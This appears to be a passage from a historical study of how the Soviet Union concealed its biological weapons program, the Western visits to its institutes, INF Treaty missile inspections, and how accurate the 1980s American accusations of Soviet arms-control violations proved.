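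The denial of current activity was false, because the program continued until at least 1992. The sentence about weapons may have been closer to the truth, since the military had begun destroying its stocks in late 1989, though Leitenberg writes that stockpiles still existed in 1990.

The denials came with some substantial offers. Americans could visit any biological site named in their memo, and their scientists could work at those sites the same year. The officials in Zaikov's office probably hoped that visitors would see only civilian laboratories. The final version added joint research on defence against germ weapons, and both versions mentioned a possible law to punish anyone who breached the convention. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to the meeting as an unpleasant story that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and added that "lying is always unproductive."

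### Who knew

Yazov, Zaikov and Shevardnadze took part in the concealment. Karpov seems to have known the truth too, despite his retreat. Alibek recalled that Biopreparat and the weapons commission wrote a reply to the Western protest, and that when he brought it to Karpov, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The story depends on Alibek's memory, but it fits Karpov's earlier attempt at openness.

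Zaikov's letter shows that Gorbachev knew about the program by 15 May 1990, and he may well have known years earlier. Leitenberg found that the program was discussed in Politburo papers as early as November 1986, under the name "Special Problems". Soviet leaders expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors into the country, and the proposals from these discussions were to destroy the germ stockpiles but keep the rest of the program. Gorbachev led the Politburo, so he can hardly have missed the subject entirely. Hoffman still considers his role before May 1990 unclear, and Gorbachev could have known that "special problems" existed without knowing what the laboratories were doing.

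Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British figures pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the program. He writes that Gorbachev repeatedly denied it existed. The Spectator (1993) reports instead that Gorbachev promised to look into the matter. Gorbachev may have given both answers at different times. The British record might settle this, but the minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the exchanges were confidential and that the government had "no plans to publish them" (Hansard, 1993). Katayev kept one letter from the correspondence, which Prime Minister John Major sent in April 1991 with an attachment on the Soviet program.

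Gorbachev had overcome the Defence Ministry's opposition to deep cuts in missiles and tanks, but he did not close the germ program. Leitenberg's explanation is that by 1990 Gorbachev faced the collapse of the Warsaw Pact, food shortages, independence movements and Yeltsin's challenge for power, and was turning to hardliners for support. Military officials were also lying to him. This explanation is plausible, but no known document records Gorbachev's reasons.

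### Why the program began

At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons work while it was agreeing to a treaty that would ban such weapons. Britain had proposed the treaty, and Moscow had opposed it until that year. Soviet and American negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. No Soviet document yet available explains why the leadership signed the treaty while expanding the program.

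The best-supported explanation is that a few well-placed people persuaded the leadership to adopt the idea. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted to revive Soviet genetics, was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. According to Pasechnik, he wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to urge a program of genetically engineered weapons on the scale of the Soviet nuclear project. Pasechnik never saw this memorandum and heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. But almost all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the decisive figure. Several thought he cared little about the weapons and wanted money and influence.

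The director of the Russian institute that Ovchinnikov once ran partly confirms this. He praised Ovchinnikov for persuading the leadership to act, and cited three secret decrees from 1973, 1981 and 1985. He described the purpose as "biosecurity", but he had no obvious reason to invent the decrees.

Ovchinnikov also needed the military's support, because the General Staff made the final decision on new weapons. Its main advocate of biological weapons was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, an organiser of military medicine who had first run the program under Stalin. Leitenberg also names senior members of the weapons commission as promoters. Historians have less evidence about what these men did in 1971 than about Ovchinnikov, and they infer much of it from the posts the men held.

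Zilinskas also describes the threats that Soviet planners saw. They thought the United States was ahead in strategic weapons. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their 4,300-kilometre border, where using nuclear weapons would have been politically risky. Leitenberg notes that Soviet germ weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets would be Europe and China. None of this shows that either threat led to the decision. Former Soviet planners spoke at length to American researchers about strategy between 1990 and 1993, but the two resulting volumes do not contain the words "biology" or "biological".

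Another possibility is that Soviet leaders thought they were keeping up with the Americans. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 called for preparations to match a large American chemical and biological program. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff could not obtain the decree but found it listed in an index to the Central Committee's closed files. The United States did have such a program in 1967. President Richard Nixon ended the biological part in November 1969, but KGB officers kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that it continued.

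The briefings are good evidence of what the scientists heard, but not of what Soviet leaders believed. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American program had ended. In August 1972, four Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories, and their leader, Health Minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet Union had decided to expand its own program months before the tour.

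The American deception campaign may have contributed to this disbelief. It began in 1965, when the FBI and the US Army started giving Moscow false information about American chemical and biological work. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent report that a secret germ weapons program had survived. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year.

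Leitenberg and Zilinskas have not been entirely consistent about the deception's effects. Their 2012 history suggested that false beliefs about American work might have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the BWC. He said that the Central Committee papers never mention it and that Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the supposed program in the United States. He also found no sign of its influence in his interviews with former officials and scientists.

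The papers don't mention the deception, but that proves little because the earliest dates from about fifteen years after the decision. The interviews are stronger evidence, though they cannot replace the records of 1971. The deception may also have encouraged work on anthrax without causing the wider decision. For now, it is a possible contributing cause, but nobody has demonstrated that it was one.

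There is stronger evidence that Soviet scientists learned from genuine American information. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one Soviet germ bomblet closely resembled a design in declassified American reports. Leitenberg adds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a recognisable forerunner in the abandoned American program.

### Yeltsin's admissions and later denials

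Early in 1992 Yeltsin, under American pressure, publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons program. Military officials had advised him in January to continue it, but on 11 April he issued a decree to end it. In a declaration to the United Nations some months later, Russian diplomats named research sites in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo and stated that all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree.

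The declaration is strong evidence because Pasechnik and Alibek also identified the sites it named, although a new president had something to gain by exposing the old government's lies. Its assurance that the work had stopped was less convincing. After further defections, the American and British governments said in September 1992 that the program was continuing, and Russia promised them access to the Defence Ministry's laboratories. Yeltsin had also promised to dismiss the officials who had run the program, but he never did, and Leitenberg writes that he lost interest.

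The official Russian account later changed. By 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the government maintained that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive program. Russia had also made it a crime to reveal information about such a program, whereas Shevardnadze's talking points had raised the prospect of punishing people who broke the convention. Zilinskas reported in 2016 that senior officials under President Vladimir Putin called the Soviet work purely defensive and lawful, and said the United States had moved its own forbidden research into universities and companies.

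These denials contradict Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev, Yeltsin's admission and Russia's own declaration to the United Nations, and the Russian government has released no military records to support them. In 2012 Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop to meet future threats. This single word is weak evidence of a new program, but Leitenberg noted two years later that Putin had neither withdrawn nor clarified it.

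## Visits and inspections on Soviet territory

Soviet papers and Yeltsin's admission established that the germ weapons program had existed. Finding out what its laboratories contained, and whether the work had stopped, required going inside them. Few foreigners had ever entered a secret Soviet site. Three members of Congress had toured the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987, and American scientists had measured a Soviet nuclear test in 1988. American inspectors had also been counting missiles under the INF Treaty since July 1988. These inspectors were far more successful than the biologists who followed in 1991.

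### Four Biopreparat institutes

Gorbachev answered the protests of 1990 by inviting British and American experts to visit Biopreparat. The fullest account of what followed is *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in the visits to all three countries. The official reports remain secret, so outsiders depend on participants' memories.

The two sides first had to agree on the length of the visits, the size of the team, vaccinations, recording equipment and the boundaries of each site. They also settled in advance which sites the team would see. These long negotiations gave Soviet officials time to clean up and to prepare cover stories, or "legends", for each institute.

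In January 1991, the team spent two weeks at four institutes: Lyubuchany and Obolensk near Moscow, Vector at Koltsovo in Siberia, and Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad. It chose these institutes because Pasechnik knew them well. Christopher Davis, a team member and the British intelligence doctor who had questioned Pasechnik, told Frontline that the hosts filled the time with speeches, banned video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. He said they had removed anything that might incriminate them, as far as they could, and that everything was "squeaky clean".

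At Obolensk, officials kept the team out of the plague laboratories and out of chambers for testing aerosols, the clouds of fine particles by which most germ weapons infect people. They said the rooms were under quarantine, which Kelly calls a spurious excuse. The team did get into a large six-sided steel chamber, where the hosts claimed the light was broken. When a colleague passed Davis a small torch, a Soviet official gripped his hand and would not let go for some minutes, apparently because the hosts took the torch for a secret sampling device.

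Davis saw pits in the chamber and heavy dents on the inside of its thick steel door. Experimenters could put animals' heads into a tube leading off the chamber to expose the animals to an aerosol. He concluded that Soviet scientists had used explosives to spread germs there. The hosts said that the door had not fitted well and that workmen had dented it with a hammer.

The most serious dispute was at Koltsovo, where technical staff admitted they were researching smallpox. The American Prospect reports that Frank Malinoski, an American virologist on the team, heard this from Soviet scientists and reported it to US intelligence. Senior officials then contradicted their staff. Davis remembers his group waiting in a room for an hour or more while the hosts telephoned around the site to decide how to answer.

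Officials at the Leningrad institute said the explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt. The machines were sealed, which is necessary for milling dried bacteria but not salt.

Laboratories that develop vaccines or study defences against germ weapons also use aerosol chambers, and even an explosive chamber might be used to study an enemy's bomblets. But Soviet officials gave no consistent defensive explanation. They spoke of farming, salt and hammers, and these poor explanations were almost as revealing as the equipment. Hoffman found that the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived.

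Kelly concedes that the team did not find a "smoking gun". The team knew what to ask about because of Pasechnik, and the visits mainly confirmed his descriptions. Alibek, who had accompanied the visitors for the Soviet side, later confirmed from America that his colleagues had deceived them. Without the two men, the team, which had at most 15 people including interpreters, might have learned little about the very large research institutes it visited.

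### The Soviet visit to America

Gorbachev had originally asked for nothing in return for his invitation, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected to see American laboratories too. In December 1991, a Soviet delegation toured Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Detrick in Maryland, Pine Bluff in Arkansas and a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania. The delegates saw derelict weapons-filling lines, old fermenters and crumbling storage bunkers at Pine Bluff. The test grids at Dugway still worked, and the Americans had recently used them for defensive trials connected with the Gulf War.

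The official Soviet position was that the United States had mothballed its program and could revive it, regardless of what Alibek had concluded from the ruins. Kelly regards this as an attempt to match the Western charges, and he is surely right about the motive. Both sides were now arguing about the purpose of old fermenters and working test sites, and the buildings alone could not settle the argument. The Americans could point to Nixon's published decision and twenty years of decay, while the Soviet side had offered no honest history of its own program.

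### The trilateral process with Russia

Britain and the United States protested to Russia again in August 1992, after a defector reported that illegal work was continuing at the Leningrad institute. On 14 September the three governments issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia declared that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines and closed its test facilities. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided visitors respected commercial secrets, and left the terms for entering military laboratories to later talks. The statement also promised six working groups on topics such as converting weapons plants and exchanging scientists, but of their planned work, only the visits to civilian sites took place.

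The first test came that November, when a Russian commission investigated the Leningrad institute on Yeltsin's orders. According to Kelly, the British and American observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong, but the observers thought the inquiry superficial and were unhappy about the work still going on at the institute.

In May 1993, the three sides agreed on "managed access", under which a host may restrict what visitors see in order to protect legitimate secrets. The visitors had to give 24 hours' notice and explain what worried them about the site. In practice, they sometimes gave notice on a Friday for a visit the following Monday.

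Their teams went to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993 and to Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. In 1999, a British minister still would not name these four places in Parliament, citing commercial confidentiality (Hansard 1999).

The hardest argument was over what counted as one site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also suspected. Russian officials defined a site by its legal owner, so they would open a neighbouring organisation's building only if the team gave up one of its other visits.

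Even so, the teams found strong evidence at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk of work done since 1975, when the BWC entered into force. They saw large production lines in buildings hardened against attack, aerosol chambers, safety equipment far beyond what the current work needed, and space for lines to fill weapons. Most of these features have little use in a vaccine factory, especially the space for filling weapons. The teams found much less evidence about what the plants were doing in 1994. Some had switched to civilian work, but Kelly thinks the collapse of the Russian economy was a major reason.

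In February and March 1994, Russian teams made return visits to two Pfizer sites in Indiana and Connecticut, a US government animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York, and Evans Medical in Liverpool. The Indiana site had been an anthrax plant in the Second World War, and its remains clearly dated from the 1940s. Evans Medical had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, and with help from government advisers it handled the visitors' requests comfortably. Pfizer, a drug company, was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to persuade it to accept the visits, and American drug companies remained hostile to inspections for years.

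The process then stalled over the military laboratories, and the Defence Ministry's institutes stayed closed. At a meeting in London in April 1994, Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their abandoned programs, but Russia gave nothing in return. Russian officials made a presentation that October, but it fell well short of a full history. New rules limited each visit to two days and required all sides to agree on its objectives. The Russians also raised the question of American and British laboratories in other countries.

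Russia's obstruction did the most to ruin the process, but Washington also let it lapse. Other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed competed for the same officials' attention. In April 1996, Foreign Minister Yevgeny Primakov wrote to Secretary of State Warren Christopher about the process and got no reply.

The visits helped bring about Yeltsin's admission, in Kelly's view, and led to the destruction of some equipment at Obolensk. But Davis's *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) ends its account of the Soviet program with a long list of unanswered questions, including what had happened to the germ cultures meant to start wartime production.

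### How the INF inspections worked

The INF Treaty, which entered into force on 1 June 1988, gave inspectors detailed data to start from. Each side declared its missiles, launchers and support equipment by type, number and location, and provided site diagrams, photographs and the dimensions of each item. The two governments updated these figures every six months and notified each other when they moved missiles.

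Baseline inspections came next, between 30 and 90 days after the treaty entered into force. Each side could visit the other's declared sites and count what was there. This gave both sides a verified starting count, from which they could subtract each missile that inspectors watched crews burn, blow up, crush or launch. When a base closed, inspectors returned to confirm that it was empty.

For 13 years, each side could also make a set number of short-notice visits each year to current and former missile sites, starting at 20. Inspectors named the site only after landing in the country. The hosts then had one hour to stop removing anything large enough to be or hide a banned item, and nine hours to bring the inspectors to the site.

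The treaty dealt separately with the missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals region. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles had a stage that looked similar from outside, so a closed canister could have held either one. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked everything leaving it that was big enough to hold an SS-20. They could measure the cargo, look inside a few canisters each year, and X-ray missiles with a machine called Cargoscan. Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket plant in Utah in the same way.

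By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers. Hafemeister gives the breakdown from a Senate report:

| Missile | Missiles destroyed | Launchers destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | 654 | 509 |
| SS-12 | 718 | 132 |
| SS-23 | 239 | 106 |
| SS-4 | 149 | 72 |
| SSC-X-4 (a cruise missile) | 80 | 6 |
| SS-5 | 5 | none listed |

The missiles in this list add up to 1,845, but one entry is probably a missile short. The Senate's figure of 3,154 warheads supports a total of 1,846 missiles, with three warheads on each of 654 SS-20s and one on each of the other 1,192 missiles. The United States gave up 856 warheads.

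A presidential report of March 1993 also listed six Soviet breaches. Soviet crews had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times, although the treaty generally required them to transport the two separately. The Soviets had reported these movements themselves. The first Soviet declaration contained errors. Crews moved training launchers without notice and briefly parked SS-20s outside the boundaries of two destruction sites. Two SS-12s were found at the Saryozek base in Kazakhstan after they should have left. In March 1990, officials at Votkinsk barred the Americans from using Cargoscan for ten days, until the Americans changed their procedures.

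Hafemeister blames most of this on sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and none of it threatened anyone. The list is also good evidence that the system worked, since it was sensitive enough to detect two stray missiles among more than 1,800.

### Seventy-two missiles that nobody declared

Early in 1990, East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23s, which the United States had not known it had. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have SS-23s too, bringing the total for the three countries to 72. The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239, so almost a quarter of the known SS-23s had been neither declared nor inspected.

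American inspectors had visited Soviet missile bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but the treaty let them inspect only declared sites. The missing missiles belonged to the armies of Soviet allies and had not been declared.

Whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty depended largely on the word "its", because each side had promised to eliminate all "its" missiles and none of the three allies had signed. Soviet officials said they had handed the SS-23s over before the treaty took effect in June 1988. The US government replied that the treaty, read as a whole, banned any transfer after the signing in December 1987. A transfer between those dates would be consistent with the Soviet statement but still violate the treaty as Washington read it.

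In September 1991, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. It also found that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, on the narrower ground that it had kept what amounted to a secret "program of cooperation" with its allies. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy the missiles' re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry the warheads, once they were released from such a program.

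American negotiators never asked about missiles in allied hands, although they could have. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee gave part of the reason in its report on the START treaty, which Hafemeister helped prepare as a committee staff member. West Germany owned Pershing I missiles that it controlled jointly with the United States. Washington did not want to discuss them, and asking about Soviet missiles in East Germany would have invited questions about American missiles in West Germany.

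This helps explain the gap in the treaty, but it is a weaker excuse for the Soviet silence. West Germany's missiles were publicly known, and it later destroyed them. The Soviet Union let the United States believe that the SS-23 was disappearing from Europe when it had given dozens to other communist governments. The failure to detect them mattered little militarily, because those governments were falling by the time the United States learned of the missiles, and Moscow could hardly have counted on using them.

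### Why missiles were easier to inspect than germs

An SS-20 was about 16 metres long and had no civilian use. The treaty banned them all, so a single missile in the wrong place was a breach. Kelly notes that every site he visited in Russia could have served peaceful or military purposes, so an inspector could count all the fermenters correctly and still not know whether they were legal.

The missile inspectors also had a declaration to check. The biologists had only intelligence, chiefly from Pasechnik and Alibek, and Kelly concludes that a full account of past work is essential for trust that a program has ended. Even a false declaration would have helped, because it would have given the visitors specific claims to disprove. But the SS-23s show how much an inspection system can depend on its declarations, since the inspectors counted accurately at the listed sites but had no right to look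 elsewhere.

Sampling might have made the greatest difference at Vector, in Koltsovo. Finding smallpox virus there would have exposed a stock that the World Health Organization had not authorised and disproved senior officials' denials, though it would not have proved that Vector was making weapons. Plague bacteria on a surface at Obolensk would have proved little, since a vaccine laboratory may keep them. The visitors had no settled right to take samples, and the struggle over the torch suggests how much their hosts feared sampling. Western companies were also wary of it, because a sample can reveal a valuable production strain.

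Rights of access are harder to judge, because governments grant them most readily where they have least to hide. Gorbachev wanted the INF Treaty and had decided to give up the missiles. The Russian military wanted to keep its laboratories closed, and better rules might only have led it to reject the whole arrangement. Clear rights would still have helped. Soviet guards would have violated the INF Treaty immediately if they had turned inspectors away from a declared missile base. Russia, however, kept its military laboratories shut while it was formally still negotiating the terms of entry, and those talks could lapse without anyone having to declare a breach.

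### The American judgment on Russia today

Without access to the military institutes, the US government has continued to judge Russia mainly from outside. According to the Arms Control Association, by 2005 the US government charged that Russia maintained an offensive program, citing Russia's reluctance to provide information and the former weapons officials who still held influential posts.

In its compliance report of April 2025, the State Department (2025) found that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating the BWC. It believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it and can now produce and use germ weapons for a range of military purposes. The published evidence is as follows:

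- Russia has given only an incomplete account of the Soviet program and no proof that it ended key activities.
- In the yearly declarations that BWC members have promised to make, it reports "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research and has never revealed its Defence Ministry sites.
- Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program.
- The main military laboratories are still closed to outsiders.
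- Russia is spending millions of dollars on renovating the Defence Ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, which once turned viruses into weapons.

This is good evidence that Russia is hiding something about its past, but much weaker evidence of a present program. A country might renovate a virus laboratory for defensive research, and a government that denies its predecessor's crimes has reason to keep the old sites closed to outsiders. The State Department's definition of a biological warfare program requires work on agents "for use or potential use as a weapon", and nothing on the public list directly shows such work. The department notes that it may have more information at a higher classification.

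Leitenberg and Zilinskas were less certain in their 2012 history. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought Russia might be keeping parts of an offensive program, but also that the situation might be better than people feared, since no outsider knew what the three military institutes had been doing since 1992. The State Department has not publicly explained what it has learned since then that would remove this doubt. In 2024 it imposed further sanctions on Russian institutes and suppliers but held no talks with Russia about the violation.

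## Scoring the American accusations of the 1980s

The State Department's finding on Russian germ weapons continues a practice that began in January 1984, when Reagan sent Congress his first noncompliance report. Officials stated in these reports how sure they were of each charge. Later evidence can therefore show how often they were right, and whether they were right more often when they sounded more certain.

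### The reports and their scale of certainty

The White House's summary of the first report (1984) covered seven issues and gave the Soviet obligation and an American finding for each. More reports followed in February and December 1985 and in March 1987, and President George H. W. Bush continued the series. In March 1993, soon after Bill Clinton took office, the executive branch sent the Senate a review of Soviet compliance with the main nuclear agreements.

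The strongest finding American officials made was a plain "violation". Weaker findings ranged from "almost certainly" a violation, through "probable" and "likely", to "potential". Below these, officials called the evidence "ambiguous" or "insufficient". In the published findings, they attached no percentages to these words and did not explain whether "probable" was stronger than "likely". They changed the wording as evidence came in. In 1984 they thought the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty, and in 1985 they dropped "almost certainly". They also raised the SS-25 from a probable violation to a definite one after more flight tests.

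The wording also reflected bargaining between agencies. In February 1987, National Security Council staff members Kraemer, Linhard and Brooks sent Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, a directive incorporating his decisions on the findings (*NSDD on Soviet Noncompliance Report*). They had gone over the draft with a representative of the CIA's director "to try to fireproof" it. In *Report on Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, Carlucci told Reagan that most of the issues were complex and contentious. A word like "likely" could therefore reflect a compromise, or a president's choice between divided agencies, as it did for nuclear testing.

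Soviet officials rejected all the charges. In February 1985 they protested formally and accused Washington of trying to "poison the atmosphere" before arms talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985).

### The senators' longer lists

Some of Reagan's supporters thought his reports were too cautious. In September 1985, a group of senators sent him a *Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations*, listing 32 violations that they said he had reported or confirmed and 22 more from the press. *Letter from Steve Symms to the President* says that nine senators signed it, including Symms.

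The list is a poor basis for scoring the accusations. It counts the alleged excess of Soviet launchers twice, against two ceilings, and includes the passage of Soviet aircraft carriers through the Turkish Straits. It also includes the SS-19, although the US government had not called the missile a violation when it raised the subject with Moscow in the 1970s. The senators also claimed to have strong evidence that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 to hide a missile test.

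The senators' numbers were often much higher than the evidence supported. Senator James McClure's list in the Congressional Record for February 1984 put 100 to 200 SS-16 missiles at Plesetsk, and the 1985 letter said 200. Later Russian accounts imply about 42 launchers. But the senators were sometimes right to go beyond the official findings. By 1987 the government had adopted two of their 22 press charges, about the use of old SS-7 missile bases and the concealment of mobile launchers.

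### The scoring rule

A better list is the secret directive that Reagan signed on 6 February 1985. Its nineteen judgments include weak suspicions and two findings that no violation had occurred. The public version left out issues that Washington had not yet raised with Moscow. Censors removed parts of the directive before its release. Most of the missing findings appear in the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a secret paper that set out what each American agency wanted to do at the next session of the Standing Consultative Commission.

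Four verdicts apply to the accusations:

- **Confirmed:** a violation is more likely than not, and the main facts no longer rest on secret American intelligence alone.
- **Confirmed, wrong on scale or purpose:** there was a violation, but American officials misjudged its size or aim.
- **Unresolved:** the evidence is too thin, or the answer depends on a term that the two governments never defined.
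- **Not borne out:** later evidence makes the charge unlikely or gives a better explanation of the facts.

The verdicts apply to the directive's allegations, not to how newspapers or senators interpreted them. The directive's first judgment combined the Soviet germ program with the use of toxins in Asia. These two charges received very different verdicts, so the table lists them separately, for a total of 20 rows.

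| Charge | Certainty claimed in 1985 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons program | Violation | Insiders, Soviet papers and Yeltsin's admission; far larger than supposed | Confirmed, wrong on scale |
| Toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | Violation | Failed laboratory checks; bee droppings in Southeast Asia; Afghan charge unproven | Not borne out |
| Radioactive debris from underground tests | Violation | Detection abroad | Confirmed |
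| Tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | A better site correction and a direct measurement | Not borne out |
| Notice of the Zapad-81 exercise | Violation | Moscow gave notice but omitted required details | Confirmed, wrong on scale |
| New missile bases at old SS-7 sites | No violation at present | Washington found a violation by 1987 | No-violation finding reversed |
| Missile submarine converted to carry cruise missiles | No violation | The Interim Agreement limited ballistic missiles only | No-violation finding stands |
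| Encrypted telemetry | Violation | Encryption not in dispute; it probably impeded verification | Confirmed |
| SS-25 as a second new missile type | Violation | Agreed figures show 67% more throw-weight than the SS-13 | Confirmed |
| SS-16s at Plesetsk | Probable violation | Russian accounts of regiments on duty until 1986 | Confirmed |
| More than 2,504 launchers and bombers | Violation | A dispute over about 30 old bombers | Unresolved |
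| More than 30 Backfire bombers a year | Some evidence, with ambiguities | A revised estimate of about 28 for 1984–85 | Unresolved |
| Backfires at Arctic bases | Inconsistent with a Soviet promise | Disputed range; no repetition by late 1985 | Unresolved |
| Throw-weight of a submarine missile | "Technical" violation | Details still secret | Unresolved |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Violation | Soviet admission in 1989 | Confirmed |
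| Fast reloading of interceptor launchers | Ambiguous | No agreed meaning of "rapid" | Unresolved |
| Mobile missile defence components | Potential violation | A relocatable system; "mobile" is debatable | Unresolved |
| Air-defence missiles able to stop warheads | Insufficient evidence | Conflicting Russian accounts | Unresolved |
| Air-defence radars in missile defence tests | Probable violation | Little new evidence | Unresolved |
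| Nationwide missile defence | "May be preparing" | Research, but no known decision to build | Not borne out |

### Zapad-81

The Warsaw Pact exercise Zapad-81 ran from 4 to 12 September 1981, when Moscow was putting heavy pressure on Poland. It involved more than 25,000 troops, enough to require advance notice under the Helsinki Final Act. The 1985 directive reads as if Moscow had given no notice. The reports of 1984 and 1987 are more careful. In 1987, Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had not announced the exercise's name or the number of troops.

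This broke a political promise, and the other signatories could see from the notice what was missing. The breach was smaller than the directive implied. Moscow's record also improved, at least formally. Reagan acknowledged in 1987 that Moscow had announced every exercise above the threshold since 1981, though it gave only minimal information and invited observers to just half of them.

### Why eight charges are unresolved

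The dispute over launcher numbers was largely about what counted as a bomber. In August 1985, a Soviet official wrote that his country had converted old Bison bombers into tankers. American analysts accepted that a few were tankers, but believed that up to 30 of the others were still bombers. In *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*, Gertz (1986) reported that a secret American document put the Soviet total between 2,522 and 2,544, although he mistakenly called the launchers warheads. This total was 18 to 40 above the permitted 2,504, or at most 1.6 per cent, so whether there was any excess could depend on how the Bisons were counted. In their letter, the senators put the excess at more than 378.

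The Backfire charges weakened within months of the directive. The revised estimate of about 28 aircraft a year had a margin of error of several aircraft, more than the excess Reagan alleged. The revision did not rule out violations in earlier years.

Soviet officials put the Backfire's best operating radius at 2,200 kilometres. American agencies agreed that it was an intermediate-range bomber. They calculated that it could reach almost all of the continental United States on a one-way flight with either an Arctic base or in-flight refuelling. To return home, it needed both and could cover only about half the country. The Soviet promise concerned the aircraft's radius of action, which normally includes the return trip, and the agencies doubted that crews could refuel it in flight. The charge was therefore weak, though these estimates do not disprove it.

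Gertz identified the submarine missile as the one now usually called the SS-N-23, which the Soviet Union first flew in June 1983. The charge apparently concerned the device that aimed and released its warheads, a device that counted towards throw-weight under SALT II. The Defense Department conceded that the missile was less destructive than the SS-19. Most agencies opposed raising the charge with Moscow because that might expose intelligence sources.

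Gertz reported that Soviet crews could reload an interceptor launcher in a little over two hours. It is unclear whether this was "rapid". A Soviet official recalled that an American negotiator discussing intercontinental missiles in 1975 had used the word to mean minutes, or perhaps an hour or two. The US government accused Moscow of possibly breaking the rule against rapid reloading before it had agreed on a definition of "rapid", and the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency did not want to discuss the word's meaning with the Soviet side until it had one.

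Later evidence on the mobile components undermines the Soviet explanation but does not prove the American charge. Soviet representatives said that the radar in question was test equipment that also helped to monitor treaties. Soviet papers show that it belonged to a missile defence system, but they do not show that the system was "mobile" in the treaty's sense.

### The tally

Apart from two findings of no violation, American officials raised 18 accusations or suspicions. Later evidence confirms five and supports two more, though officials misjudged their scale. Three were not borne out, and eight remain unresolved. American officials were therefore right, at least in part, about seven of the ten charges that later evidence can settle.

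The result is similar when counted by agreement. In October 1985, Reagan (1985) wrote to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that the Soviet Union had violated six agreements and probably a seventh. He was right about five of the seven: SALT II, the ABM Treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the BWC and the Helsinki Final Act. He was probably wrong about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Geneva Protocol, where the charge rested on alleged toxin attacks.

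Several verdicts are debatable. A reader more sceptical of the accusations might move the encryption and SS-16 charges to "unresolved", because nobody outside government can measure how much encryption impeded verification, and the Russian accounts of the SS-16 may share a source. That reader might also reject both Backfire charges. A less sceptical reader might accept the charges about launcher numbers, the submarine missile and mobile components, and treat the charge about a nationwide defence as unresolved.

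| Scoring | Right, at least in part | Not borne out | Unresolved | Settled "violations" that were right | Settled weaker findings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| Doubtful cases against the accusers | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Doubtful cases for the accusers | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 of 9 | 2 of 3 |

The record thus ranges from even to very good, depending on how one scores the doubtful cases. The accusations of toxin attacks and large nuclear tests count as errors under all three scorings, while those about the germ program, the radar, the SS-25, the debris and Zapad-81 always count as successes.

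### Did certainty go with accuracy?

In every version of the count, plain findings of "violation" proved right more often than weaker ones, which suggests that officials had some sense of how good their evidence was. But there are too few charges to prove it. In the main count, seven of the ten settled charges were right, and six of those seven were plain violations. Of the 120 ways to choose which seven of the ten charges prove right, 22 put at least six among the plain violations. If the wording had no relation to accuracy, a result at least this good would therefore occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

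Even that calculation wrongly treats the charges as independent. The SS-25 was the subject of one charge, an example in the encryption charge and a reason for concern about the old SS-7 sites. The suspicion of a nationwide defence rested on the radar charge and four others, so a single mistake about Soviet missile defence plans could have affected several judgments.

The open record is also uneven. The charges officials were surest about often concerned things that sensors could detect directly, such as a huge radar or radioactive debris, and these were also the easiest to confirm later. Missile defence tests left less public evidence. Opening the Russian Defence Ministry's archive might strengthen or undermine the weaker findings.

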